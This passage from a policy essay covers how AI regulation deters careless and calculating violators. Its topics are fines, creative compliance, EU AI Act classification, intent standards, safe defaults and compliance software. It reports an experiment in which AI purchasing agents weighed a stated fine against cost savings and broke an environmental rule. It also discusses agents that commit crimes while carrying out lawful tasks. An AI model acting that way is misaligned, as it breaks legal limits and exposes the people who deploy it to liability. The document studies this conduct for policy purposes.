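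Almost two thirds nonetheless said that hearing about a penalty elsewhere had at some point led them to act. Usually they reviewed their existing controls, but 32 percent said they had changed equipment. Those who thought detection likely or fines large were no more likely to have acted than the others, which doesn't fit well with the theory that penalties work through fear. Kagan and colleagues concluded that news of a penalty mostly reminds well-meaning firms to check their own operations and reassures them that competitors who cheat get caught.

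Respondents to the survey described their own good behavior, and each worked at a firm with somebody in charge of compliance, so the most careless firms may be missing. The American environmental laws had also been in force for 25 years, and many managers in the longer interviews considered breaking them out of the question, whatever the latest fine. An AI law in its first year would be a new program, and Kagan and colleagues say the results reveal little about new programs, where publicized penalties may matter more, or about deliberate evaders.

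Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied what firms did instead of what managers remembered, and found a much larger effect. They followed 217 large American paper mills from 1988 to 1996. After one additional fine in a state, that state's violation rate fell by about two thirds over the next year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the one that was fined. Formal orders and notices that carried no fine had no detectable effect.

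The mills differ from the surveyed firms in ways that may explain this. Large mills had to report their discharges every month, so the regulator could see most violations without looking for them, but a mill didn't know whether anyone would act on them. Only eight of the 23 state and federal authorities in the study fined any mill for exceeding its discharge limits, so every mill in the state could learn from one fine that its regulator was willing to impose one. Shimshack and Ward also argue that truly accidental violations were unusual, which puts the mills closer to calculating evaders than to careless actors.

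Both results could hold for AI. A large employer might learn from a fine for missing hiring audits that the city has started to enforce its law. It would learn much less if the city still couldn't tell which employers with no reported audit the law covers.

### Catching more violators or fining them more

A 10 percent chance of a 600,000 euro fine and a 20 percent chance of a 300,000 euro fine have the same expected penalty. Because catching violators costs money and raising the fine doesn't, a government trying to save money might prefer rare, very large fines. Becker found that this argument holds if offenders are indifferent to risk, and holds even more strongly if they dislike it. It fails for offenders who enjoy risk, because they respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size.

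Very large, rarely imposed fines also raise practical problems. Becker notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. Heyes adds that regulators make mistakes, and an enormous fine is a terrible thing to impose on an innocent firm. Such a fine also can't draw the attention of Scholz's overworked managers if they almost never hear about it.

The evidence is mixed on whether the likelihood or the severity of punishment deters more. In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Earnhart and Friesen (2023) compared the two using data on wastewater from American chemical plants. Where enforcement was already strong, both deterred pollution, and likelihood had the larger effect. Where it was weak, a small increase in either led to more pollution. In an earlier laboratory experiment with the same main title, Friesen (2012) found that raising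 the size of the penalty deterred more than an equivalent rise in its probability. In *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* (Friesen and Earnhart, 2012), a survey of regulated facilities, the two mattered equally.

The finding about weak enforcement is the most unsettling for new AI laws. An earlier version of the study, *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Earnhart and Friesen, 2014), which covers 508 large plants between 1995 and 2001, offers an explanation. Some managers comply because they think they should, but a small threat of a fine may lead them to see the fine as a low price for breaking the rules. The data record discharges, not motives, so this is only a reasonable guess, but it suggests that a token fine can be worse than none for people who would have obeyed anyway.

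Software agents that buy things for companies can make the same switch. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, gave AI agents an environmental regulation and a list of suppliers, with certified suppliers costing nearly twice as much as the others. Stating a penalty could lead an agent to weigh the fine against the saving and choose the violation. Compliance differed by as much as 46 percentage points between models under identical conditions. Some models treated the rule as binding however it was worded, while others broke it when the penalty was low. A company could therefore become a calculating evader even if none of its staff had weighed the fine against the saving.

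### Violators who cannot pay

A fine can't take more than the violator has. Heyes uses the lawyers' term "judgement proof" for firms whose assets are smaller than the penalty they might face. A firm with 20 million euros in turnover may rent its servers, build on an open-weight model and own very little. If it could pay at most 200,000 before going bankrupt, a maximum fine of 600,000 is effectively a maximum of 200,000, and the firm would gain by breaking a rule to save 400,000 even if it were certain to be caught.

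European law requires authorities to consider the economic viability of small firms when they impose penalties. This protects a careless firm from ruin over an honest mistake, but it also means a calculating firm can expect that it would probably survive a fine.

A company can shield itself from penalties and lawsuits by moving risky work into a subsidiary with few assets. Heyes cites evidence that large firms in the US did this with hazardous work, and an AI company could do the same with its riskiest product. Courts can hold the parent responsible if they decide that the subsidiary was set up to avoid liability, but when Heyes wrote, there had been too few cases to predict how often they would.

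One remedy is to require liability insurance, so that the money is there when something goes wrong and the insurer has a reason to check on its customer. Another is to prosecute managers, who can't pass a prison sentence on to the company. Some managers Kagan and colleagues interviewed said that only a prison sentence for someone in their own position would influence them. Heyes expects companies to respond by rewriting job descriptions so that nobody in particular is responsible for compliance, which would make carelessness more likely.

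The two friends with the retouching app are also judgement proof if the app is all they have. That hardly matters here, because they weren't thinking about fines when they left out the filter.

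## Writing the duty: who is covered and what state of mind counts

An authority can fine only people whom the law covers, and in many cases only those who broke it in a particular state of mind. Both conditions depend on the statute's wording, which is hard to draft because a phrase that protects an honest mistake can also help a dishonest company avoid a fine.

### Bright lines and broad standards

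Suppose a legislature wants employers to audit hiring software that rejects many applicants. It could set a bright-line rule that covers any employer whose software rejects more than 1,000 applicants a year, or a broad standard that applies whenever software significantly affects people's chances of finding work.

A bakery chain can check the bright line by counting, but to apply the standard it would probably need a lawyer, and it might still guess wrong. The bright line also helps evaders. A company whose software rejects 1,800 people a year can divide its hiring between two subsidiaries that reject 900 each, and neither needs an audit. Splitting wouldn't help under the standard, because the software would still affect the same people.

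Clear thresholds don't make every careless firm comply. The thresholds for reporting toxic releases were clear, and small plants still failed to report. A threshold also makes honest and dishonest firms look alike, because an employer that rejects 990 people may have stayed under the limit on purpose or may simply be small. Standards can be just as hard for outsiders to check, as New York found with a hiring law whose coverage depends on how much weight an employer gives its software.

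### Obeying the letter of a rule

McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, uses "creative compliance" to mean satisfying the words of a law while defeating its purpose. She writes mainly about tax and company accounts. Some taxpayers pay willingly, some complain and pay, and some hide cash. Creative compliers instead have lawyers repackage what they do so that it falls outside a costly rule or inside an exemption. Precise definitions and rigid thresholds help them because they can see exactly what to avoid.

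For example, some British financial firms avoided national insurance, a payroll charge, by paying large bonuses in shares. The government extended the charge to anything traded on a recognized exchange. Firms then switched to paying in fine wine, which was easy to sell but not traded on such an exchange.

McBarnet's best example concerns company debts. British companies had to include their subsidiaries in their accounts, and a 1985 statute counted a venture as a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half of its equity capital or controlled who sat on its board. A company that wanted to keep a risky venture out of its accounts could take half the shares and let its bank take the other half. Each side appointed half the directors, but the company's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one. With three directors on each side, the company would win every vote by six to three, yet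 the venture would not meet the definition of a subsidiary.

Nobody knows whether such a scheme is legal until a court decides, and regulators often don't challenge the scheme. Even a company that loses in court has argued about the law instead of ignoring it, so it usually avoids the penalties and disgrace of fraud. McBarnet sees this as a problem for responsive regulation, whose harsher measures are meant for violators. A regulator can't use them on a creative complier until it has shown that the company broke a rule.

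### Clauses against circumvention

British lawmakers and regulators responded with broader powers. A 1989 statute defined a subsidiary by whether the parent actually controlled it, and legislators refused to elaborate. A new accounting standard made companies report the substance of their transactions, whatever their legal form. Company law also required directors to depart from a detailed rule if following it would not give a true and fair view of the company.

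All of these weakened in use. The accounting standard took nine years and four drafts. Companies demanded guidance, and some treated the official examples as new rules. Pairs of companies formed joint ventures, each owning half, and claimed that neither had control. In one leading tax case, the judges remarked that a scheme's many transactions were "all over by lunch" and had no business purpose. Designers of later schemes made them last longer and gave them a business purpose, which they carefully recorded in meeting minutes.

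The panel that enforced the accounting rules was also reluctant to use its powers. In its first ten years, it never used the requirement of a true and fair view to override creative compliance. McBarnet suggests that the panel feared that losing in court would encourage more avoidance, and that it thought the power was too blunt.

Her evidence comes largely from interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators. It is useful for understanding how avoidance works, but it can't show how common avoidance is, or how many schemes companies abandoned because the broad powers made them nervous. David Tweedie, who chaired the board that wrote the accounting standards, compared the board to a cross-eyed javelin thrower, who may not win but keeps the crowd alert. This kind of uncertainty probably deters some evaders, but it also worries honest firms.

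A drafter can reduce that drawback by keeping the bright line and adding a clause that applies only to people who arranged their affairs to get around it. In the hiring example, the clause would forbid employers to divide their recruitment among several companies to stay below 1,000 rejections. The bakery chain could ignore the clause because it hasn't rearranged anything. But the authority would have to prove that an employer reorganized to avoid the rule, and companies reorganize for many reasons.

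### How European providers classify their own systems

The EU AI Act combines several of these techniques. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and Annex III lists uses that normally make a system high-risk, such as hiring. Article 6, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the July amendments, lets a provider decide that its listed system is not high-risk.

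To do so, the provider must conclude that the system poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. The system must also meet one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A program that files CVs by job title might be exempt from high-risk status, but one that scores the candidates should not be. A system that profiles people, which roughly means it uses their personal data to evaluate them automatically, is always high-risk.

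The provider makes the assessment itself and must write down its reasons before it sells the system. It must also show them to an authority on request and register the system in an EU database. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a legal analysis, notes that the European Commission appears to regard the four conditions as a complete list. On that reading, a provider can't claim the exemption just because its system seems harmless.

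The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared in May, more than three months after the Act's deadline, and are not binding. They address several kinds of creative compliance. A provider can't avoid high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its advertising or examples promote them. According to the law firm Freshfields, a provider can't avoid it by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts either, even if the parts are AI agents that work together. *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm William Fry, adds that the draft covers private companies doing delegated work for public authorities, so an authority can't avoid the Act by outsourcing.

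These measures can also catch careless firms. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft guidelines treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. A small company that sells a general writing assistant without thinking about recruitment might therefore become the provider of a high-risk hiring system. It could prevent this by stating clear limits in its manuals, contracts and advertising, but it would need to know about the guidelines first.

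The Commission had proposed abolishing registration for exempt systems. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council and the Parliament kept a simplified version after the EU's data protection bodies objected. Registration should spare European authorities some of New York's trouble with silent employers, because they will have a list of providers that claim the exemption and can check a sample. The list won't include providers that have never heard of the Act or that maintain their system falls outside Annex III.

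### Honest and deliberate misclassification

Article 80 of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online, sets out the procedure for misclassified systems. An authority with sufficient reason to doubt a provider's claim that its system is not high-risk evaluates the system. If the system is high-risk, the authority orders the provider to comply and may set a deadline. A provider that misses the deadline faces a fine. A provider that misclassified its system to circumvent the requirements also faces a fine, and nothing in the article lets it avoid that fine by meeting the deadline.

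A provider who honestly misunderstood "preparatory task" therefore pays only what compliance would have cost. But sparing honest providers also lowers the expected penalty for evasion. If the penalty is F, and an authority catches a misclassification with probability p and can then prove the motive with probability q, the expected penalty falls from p × F to p × q × F.

The firm in the earlier example has a turnover of 20 million euros, saves 400,000 by ignoring its duties and faces a maximum fine of 600,000. If authorities can prove the motive half the time, its expected penalty is at most 0.5 × 600,000, or 300,000, even if they catch every misclassification. The firm would have to comply once caught, but it would keep what it had already saved. The difficulty of proving motive matters much less for a firm with the same savings and a turnover of 1 billion. Its maximum fine is 30 million,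 so the chance of detection needed to deter it rises only from 1.3 to 2.7 percent.

An authority could look for a provider's motive by comparing its written assessment with its sales pitch or internal messages. The assessment alone is weak evidence of good faith, since an evader can write a careful one, much as the tax planners recorded a business purpose. Sometimes the authority will have an easier route under Article 99 of the EU AI Act, which makes it a violation to give an authority misleading information in reply to a request, whatever the provider's reason for the original classification. These powers will not be seriously tested for some time, because the duties for Annex III systems begin only on 2 December 2027.

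### How much fault a law requires

After settling whom the duty covers, a drafter still has to decide how blameworthy a violator must be. The two photo apps from the beginning show how much this choice matters. The friends never checked what their app would do, while the larger company left out the filter on purpose.

| State of mind required | What the authority must prove | Are the friends liable? | Is the company liable? |
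|---|---|---|---|
| None (strict liability) | That the violation happened | Yes | Yes |
| Negligence | That a reasonably careful person would have prevented it | Probably | Yes |
| Recklessness | That the violator saw a serious risk and went ahead | No | Yes |
| Knowledge | That the violator knew what the app was doing | Not until somebody tells them | Yes |
| Intent | That the violator wanted the result | No | Doubtful, since it wanted revenue and tolerated the images |

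The operators of the anonymous website, who sell nothing but undressed photos, are liable on every row, but no authority can reach them. A law that requires intent could therefore cover only these operators, the one violator of the three it can't punish.

The EU's ban on such apps starts on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The ban requires different degrees of fault for providers and deployers. A provider can be liable without intending harm if it fails to guard against foreseeable images, which comes close to negligence. A deployer is liable only if it uses the system in order to make them. This division seems sensible because the provider can test the app and add a filter, while a wedding photographer who uses it to remove dust spots has little chance of discovering the problem.

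A legislature can also use several rows of the table in one law. *Criminal Enforcement of Environmental Laws* (Cooney, Starr and colleagues, 1995) describes how US water pollution law does this, so that the same discharge can bring different penalties depending on the violator's state of mind. Authorities can impose administrative and civil penalties without showing any intent. Violating a permit negligently is a misdemeanor, and violating it knowingly is a felony. Violators who also know they are putting another person in imminent danger commit a more serious felony.

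European authorities take fault into account when they set the fine. Article 99 directs them to consider whether the violation was intentional or negligent, how responsible the violator was given the precautions it had taken, whether it cooperated, and whether it reported the violation itself. Suppose two providers sell hiring tools with the same flaw, but one tested its tool every month and the other never did. Both have broken the rule, but the authority can fine the provider that never tested much more heavily. The article doesn't specify how much each factor counts, so a small firm can't predict the fine for an honest mistake, and authorities in different countries may weigh the factors differently.

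### What a violator has to know

The word "knowingly," common in statutes, can mean either that people knew what they were doing or that they also knew it was illegal. Cooney and colleagues show that American courts have mostly chosen the first reading, which is easier to prove, for environmental crimes. In a case about a company that shipped sulfuric acid, the Supreme Court allowed a prosecution that did not claim the company knew the labeling rule. The Court reasoned that anyone who handles obviously dangerous materials should expect regulation. It left room to excuse a shipper who honestly believed the acid was distilled water, and it suggested that harmless goods such as pencils or dental floss might need a different approach.

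The Court took the opposite view in a food stamp case. Prosecutors had to prove that defendants knew they were not authorized to possess the stamps, because otherwise the law would have criminalized conduct that looked innocent.

The easier test can be harsh. An appeal court upheld the felony convictions of a sewage plant's managers for exceeding the plant's permitted discharge by 6 percent over fourteen months. Cooney and colleagues, describing the law as of 1995, worry that the test amounts to strict liability for the companies that try hardest to comply, since anyone with a permit knows that regulations exist.

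If an AI law says only "knowingly," judges must decide whether AI is more like acid, which people expect to be regulated, or dental floss, which they don't. An app that undresses people in photos seems close to acid, but a program that sorts job applications may seem as harmless as dental floss to the bakery chain that bought it. The meaning of "knowingly" matters in Colorado, where the attorney general may refuse a cure period to anyone who knowingly broke the state's AI Act. If the word means knowing the law, an employer that never reads the Act can always claim ignorance. If it means only knowing that the software ranked the applicants, nearly every careless employer counts as a knowing violator.

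Some of the cases in between involve wilful blindness, which means suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirmation. Courts can treat it as equivalent to knowledge. In one case that Cooney and colleagues discuss, a court reversed a conviction for sending hazardous waste to a facility without a permit, because the government had not proved that the defendant knew about the missing permit or had wilfully failed to find out. If the larger photo company's engineers warned that the app probably undresses people, and management canceled the test that would have confirmed it, the company would be wilfully blind. The two friends would not be, because they never suspected anything.

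### The intent requirement in Texas

Texas requires intent, the bottom row of the table, for its main prohibitions. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) bans developing or deploying AI in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Evidence that a hiring tool rejects far more women than men does not by itself show intent. Some of the prohibitions, including the one on sexual deepfakes, apply only to people who act with the "sole intent" of causing the result.

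There is a good case for this approach. A chatbot that talks to millions of people will sooner or later encourage one of them to do something dangerous. If every such reply broke the law, all developers would be violators, and the attorney general could pursue whichever ones he disliked. Under the Texas Act, an honest developer knows that an accident won't make it a violator. This matters beyond AI companies. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, point out that the Act also covers ordinary Texas businesses that use AI or provide it to customers. Fines do little to deter people who have never heard of a rule, so sparing them may not weaken deterrence much.

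The strongest objection to the Texas Act is that it gives the state almost no remedy for careless harm. If nobody intended the result, there is no violation, and the attorney general cannot use the Act even to seek a court order to fix the system. The Act allows 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue, but because a violation requires intent, this mostly benefits people who meant to break the law.

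Intent is also hard to prove. Ferraro and Saber advise companies to keep a record of what they intend their systems to do. This is good advice for honest companies, but it is equally useful to an evader who wants a respectable purpose on file. "Sole intent" is even harder to prove. The larger photo company could claim a second purpose by saying that its app also removes red-eye. The Act instructs courts to interpret it broadly, but the word "sole" is difficult to read broadly.

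The attorney general has much more power to investigate than to punish. After a single complaint, he can demand a description of a system's purpose, data, known limitations and safeguards. Ferraro and Saber expect many companies to be reviewed and few to be penalized. The reviews may still help if, like the workplace inspections that Scholz studied, they alert busy managers to a risk they had overlooked.

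Texas could have protected honest firms by requiring intent only for penalties. The attorney general could then have ordered a careless developer to repair its system, with no fine unless it refused. Article 80 works roughly this way for misclassified systems. So does the American water law at its lower levels, though it also lets an agency fine a violator who was not at fault.

### When an AI agent breaks the rule

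AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision, can break rules that nobody involved meant to break. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, purchasing agents sometimes chose an uncertified supplier because the fine was smaller than the saving. An agent is not a legal person, so the law can't hold it responsible, and any fault has to lie with the user, the company that deployed the agent or the developer.

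*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines cases in which no one involved seems to be at fault. A user gives an agent a lawful task, and the agent commits a crime while carrying it out. The user did not want the crime, and the developer could not predict it. If the agent hired people online to do parts of the job, they may not have known that they were helping with a crime. Krook uses the established term "responsibility gap" to describe harm for which no one is held responsible.

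A law that requires intent would let evaders exploit this gap. A company could tell its purchasing agent to find the lowest price and then never read the agent's records. The authority would have to show that the company wanted the violation or, under a knowledge standard, that it suspected one and looked away. Strict liability removes this advantage because the company is liable regardless of what it knew, which gives it a reason to check. But strict liability would also penalize a small business that installed a popular assistant and had no practical way of seeing the risk.

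Krook would hold users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and would create separate, intent-based offenses for knowingly bypassing an agent's safeguards. Developers would be strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. The proposal suits both careless users and evaders fairly well, but "common knowledge" is a broad standard, and a bakery owner may not know what all engineers know about agents. An authority could clarify the standard by publishing a list of known risks, but evaders would then look for risks that were not on it.

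*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes looking for evidence of human fault in the system itself. In its example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user's request is too general to show knowledge or wilful blindness. Under the proposal, courts would examine the goals the system pursued as evidence of intent, what it was able to predict as evidence of foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care people took. They would then trace these features back to choices by the developer, the deployer and the user.

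This would help an authority that has no incriminating emails, but it works better against developers than against users. A developer can test what its agent predicts and how it behaves. A user may never see her agent's predictions, so inferring what she foresaw from what the agent predicted would blame her for choosing a very capable agent. A court can apply the ordinary standard of negligence to the choices that users and deployers make themselves, such as whether an agent may spend money without approval or whether anyone reads its records.

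## Making compliance the default for inattentive developers

A negligence standard might make the two friends with the retouching app liable, but they would learn about it only when somebody complained, too late to do much for the people whose photos had already gone through the app. It would be better to influence what they build. They made the app mostly from parts other people supplied: a downloaded model, copied sample code and rented hosting. If the sample code had come with a filter that refuses to undress people, their app would have had one too, whether or not they knew about the ban.

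A default is what a tool does when its user changes nothing. The inattention that makes careless developers miss a rule also tends to make them keep a good default. In the earlier example, 40 percent of firms knew a rule and 24 percent of all firms complied with it. Suppose half of the firms that don't know the rule use a tool that complies by default. These firms are 30 percent of the total, so compliance rises to 54 percent, slightly more than the regulator would achieve by doubling awareness.

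A regulator that wanted to use defaults to support the EU's ban on intimate images could take four steps:

1. Find the tools that most small developers of photo apps use. There are probably few of them, since people in a hurry tend to pick the popular option.
2. Persuade or require the makers of those tools to include a filter and turn it on.
3. Let developers turn the filter off, but only through a deliberate act, such as changing a named setting and typing a reason, and have the tool keep a record.
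4. Count who turned it off, and read the reasons.

Some developers need to be able to switch the filter off because filters make mistakes. A dermatology clinic, for example, can't use software that keeps blocking pictures of skin. Recording the reason a developer gives for switching it off also provides evidence of their state of mind. A developer who never touched the filter was probably careless at worst, but one who switched it off and typed "customers want this" will struggle to claim ignorance.

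### Turning on two-step login

Much of the evidence on defaults comes from account security. Two-step login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. *Introducing security defaults* (Weinert, 2020) describes Microsoft's efforts to get its business customers to use it. Microsoft had promoted it heavily, and the company's data suggested that it would stop more than 99.9 percent of account takeovers. Yet by the most optimistic measure, only about 9 percent of users in organizations ever encountered it.

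In October 2019 Microsoft began turning on its "security defaults" automatically for new customers. By January 2020 they were on at more than 60,000 new organizations, and another 5,000 had asked for them. Only a few hundred had switched them off, mostly to use more detailed security controls. A customer who leaves the default may be moving to something stricter, so the reasons for opting out matter as well as the number who do.

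By May 2022, Microsoft's default security settings covered more than 30 million organizations. *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022) reports that these organizations experienced 80 percent less compromise than Microsoft's customers overall. Microsoft did not assign customers to the settings at random, so the comparison could overstate or understate their effect. New organizations might have had fewer forgotten accounts for attackers to find, but Microsoft designed the settings for organizations without security staff, which Weinert describes as often the most vulnerable.

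Google enrolled more than 150 million people in two-step verification without waiting for them to ask, and attackers then broke into half as many of those people's accounts, as Kim (2022) reported in *Making you safer with 2SV*. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023) estimates that the protection reduces risk by 99.22 percent for commercial accounts, and by 98.56 percent even for accounts with leaked passwords. It's unclear why the figures differ so much, but Google may already have blocked many suspicious logins, leaving fewer for the second step to prevent. Google's figure is probably the safer guide to the effect of a default, because it comes from people who hadn't chosen the protection themselves.

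GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, went further and made two-step login compulsory for many contributors from March 2023. Nearly 95 percent of the contributors required to enroll that year did so, according to GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024). That is far above Microsoft's 9 percent, though programmers are not typical users.

### Databases that anyone could open

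For years, several popular databases accepted connections from any computer on the internet without a password. *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017), by the security company Rapid7, attributes this to a wish to make the software easy to try. In January 2017, Rapid7 found about 56,000 exposed servers running one such database, MongoDB, and criminals were holding half of them to ransom.

In February 2012, a developer raised the problem that MongoDB, a database program, accepted connections from other computers by default. According to *It's the Data, Stupid*, by Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, MongoDB's makers took more than two years to change the default so that a new database accepted connections only from the computer it ran on. The number of open databases grew even after the change. In late 2015, the news site Security Affairs reported that Shodan's founder had found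 5,000 more since July.

*Number of leaking MongoDB databases increasing* (2015) quotes the founder's two explanations for the increase: many people seemed to be changing the new default to something less secure, or they may have upgraded the program and kept their old settings. The count doesn't prove that the new default failed, because MongoDB may have been gaining users at the same time. But it suggests that a new default can leave existing installations unchanged.

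Microsoft's automatic security settings at first covered only new customers. In 2022 the company extended them to older organizations that had never changed their security settings, starting with those whose software could handle a second login step. Administrators saw a prompt when they logged in and could accept, postpone the decision for up to 14 days, or explicitly refuse. An AI toolmaker could extend its default settings in the same way to apps that already run on its older versions.

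Regulators also need to find out whose default applies. Many of the exposed databases ran on rented cloud servers, and Rapid7 found that most of the hosting companies it examined did not offer ready-made installations secure by default. A developer who used a ready-made installation would get the hosting company's settings, whatever the database's makers had intended.

Redis, another database, switches to a protected mode by default if its owner leaves it open to every network and sets no password. Rapid7's *NICER Protocol Deep Dive* (2020) found more than 100,000 Redis servers on the internet. About 75 percent required a password, and another 9 percent were in protected mode. The owners of that 9 percent had probably changed nothing, so the default protected them. *NoSQL security* (2022) compared several products and found that databases that require a login by default, such as MySQL and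 Cassandra, mostly had better results than those that don't.

Developers of AI tools have begun to repeat the mistake. The Model Context Protocol is a standard way to connect AI models to other programs and data. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a survey of the servers that provide these connections, found that 6.8 percent were open without authentication. Three insecure settings accounted for most of these cases, and they were the easiest choices in the templates developers start from. The authors recommend templates that refuse outside connections until the developer allows them. They did not test whether safer templates reduce errors, but the same three settings would be unlikely to recur so often if each developer had chosen them independently.

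### Templates and checklists for AI

Many AI duties can't be switched on by default like two-step login, because they require somebody to write something or make a judgment. Tools can still do part of the work. A website that hosts datasets and models could attach the original license to every copy of a dataset, so that nobody omits it through carelessness. It could also refuse to publish a model until the developer describes its limitations or selects "not tested". The "not tested" option is important because a developer who has tested nothing and has no honest way to say so will probably make something up.

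The European Commission's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) is a voluntary checklist on matters such as fairness and human oversight. Finch and Butt (2025) reviewed 41 documents on AI governance in *Gaps in AI-Compliant Complementary Governance Frameworks' Suitability* and found ALTAI more accessible than the alternatives. But they cite a finding that it overlooks 69 percent of known AI security vulnerabilities, so a small firm could answer every question honestly and wrongly conclude that its system was secure. They want simple procedures that organizations with few resources can follow, with results that an auditor can check.

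Only people who know they might have a duty will look for a checklist on a government website. The tools developers already use would help more of the careless ones if they asked the checklist's questions at the moment of publication.

### Software that checks compliance

Checking compliance by hand is expensive. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate that assessing a single system under the EU AI Act costs 7,500 euros. The paper tests whether language models could do the job by reading a company's technical documentation.

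The researchers had a language model write 120 extracts from the documentation of invented high-risk systems, such as software for credit scoring or supervising exams. Each extract concerned one article of the Act, and the researchers steered about two thirds of them toward violations. Six people with legal training scored how likely each extract was to comply, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), with three scoring each extract. Ten language models did the same task, and the researchers compared their scores with the experts' median.

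The models' agreement with the experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts on 113 of the 120 extracts. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

Some of the models were too lenient. The weakest, o3-mini, scored 54 percent of the extracts higher than the experts did and only 2 percent lower. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh made it less lenient but worse on the other measures. Leniency is dangerous in a tool for careless firms, because a firm that passes has no reason to look further.

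The experts' agreement with one another was also only 0.65 on a similar scale. They gave one credit-scoring extract a 1 and two 5s. A model that matched the median expert could therefore still be wrong about what a court would decide, and courts had not yet interpreted these articles. Such a tool also checks only what the company wrote. A careless firm could use it to find a missing section, but an evader could keep rewriting the document until it passed, without changing the system.

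*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) proposes software that would both find and repair violations. An "Inspector" examines the AI system and reports which dataset or component breaks which provision. A "Mechanic" then makes the repair, for example by correcting the data or retraining the model, and the process repeats until the system passes inspection. Marino and Lane want the software to run throughout a system's life, because a manual assessment may be out of date by the time it is finished.

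They consider wrongly passing a system the most serious error, since the Mechanic then doesn't fix the violation. The Inspector also needs complete and current information, some of which comes from suppliers that may be mistaken or dishonest, and verifying it without direct access is an unsolved problem. If the Mechanic keeps adjusting a system until a flawed Inspector approves it, the Mechanic may end up with violations the Inspector can't detect instead of a compliant system. An occasional check by a person or by different software would reduce that risk.

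Developers who get mostly false warnings may start ignoring the real ones. In the survey of AI servers, ordinary scanning software overstated one type of vulnerability by a factor of six.

### Who should have to supply the safe default

Toolmakers often have a reason to prefer the easy setting to the safe one, as they did with the open databases. Some will therefore change their defaults only if the law requires it. The law could instead put the duty on the many developers who build on their tools.

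Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, examine this choice for people and companies that modify somebody else's model. These downstream developers are numerous. One website, Hugging Face, hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Downstream developers can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which further training on ordinary, harmless data made language models less safe. The paper sets out three options, which a government can combine:

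| Option | Examples | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream developers | Register, update the documentation, test the modified model | Regulator can act directly against a risky modification | Covers a huge and varied group; small firms may lack the money or the information to comply |
| Regulate the original developer | Test how modifications could raise risk, restrict some of them, vet customers | Fewer firms to supervise; builds on work they already do | Cannot foresee every modification; may restrict harmless ones |
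| Add no new regulation | Clarify liability for harm, publish voluntary guidance | Cheap, with no new duties | May give firms too little reason to reduce risks |

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance, along with duties on original developers that cover the risks of modification. They would add targeted duties for downstream developers who can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. This order makes sense for careless actors, who are mostly downstream and hard to find. It works less well for open-weight models, because the original developer has little control over a model once people have downloaded it.

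Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, give a further reason not to regulate downstream firms alone. In their mathematical model, a model maker builds a general-purpose model to some level of safety, and an app company then adapts it and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue. If the model maker brings safety to *a* and the app company raises it to *b*, their profits are:

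model maker: δ × r × b − c₀ × a²

app company: (1 − δ) × r × b − c₁ × (b − a)²

Here r is the revenue per unit of safety, δ is the model maker's share of it, and c₀ and c₁ are the two firms' costs. Costs grow with the square of effort.

In the paper's main example, r and both costs equal 1. If the firms split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 of safety, because adding more would cost it more than the extra revenue it would receive. The product's safety therefore reaches 0.50 without any regulation.

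Now suppose the law requires the app company to reach at least 0.49. This looks harmless, since the product is already safer than that. But the model maker now knows that the app company must reach 0.49 whatever it starts from. It can therefore spend nothing on safety and still collect half the revenue. The app company does all the work, barely breaks even, and stops at 0.49. If the law instead requires the model maker to reach 0.5 and the app company to reach 1, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did without a law:

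| Rule | Model maker adds | App company adds | Final safety | Model maker's profit | App company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| App company must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Model maker must reach 0.5, app company 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The firms wouldn't reach the third row on their own. If the model maker voluntarily invested 0.5, the app company would still add only 0.25 and keep most of the benefit. A rule that binds both lets each firm invest without worrying that the other won't.

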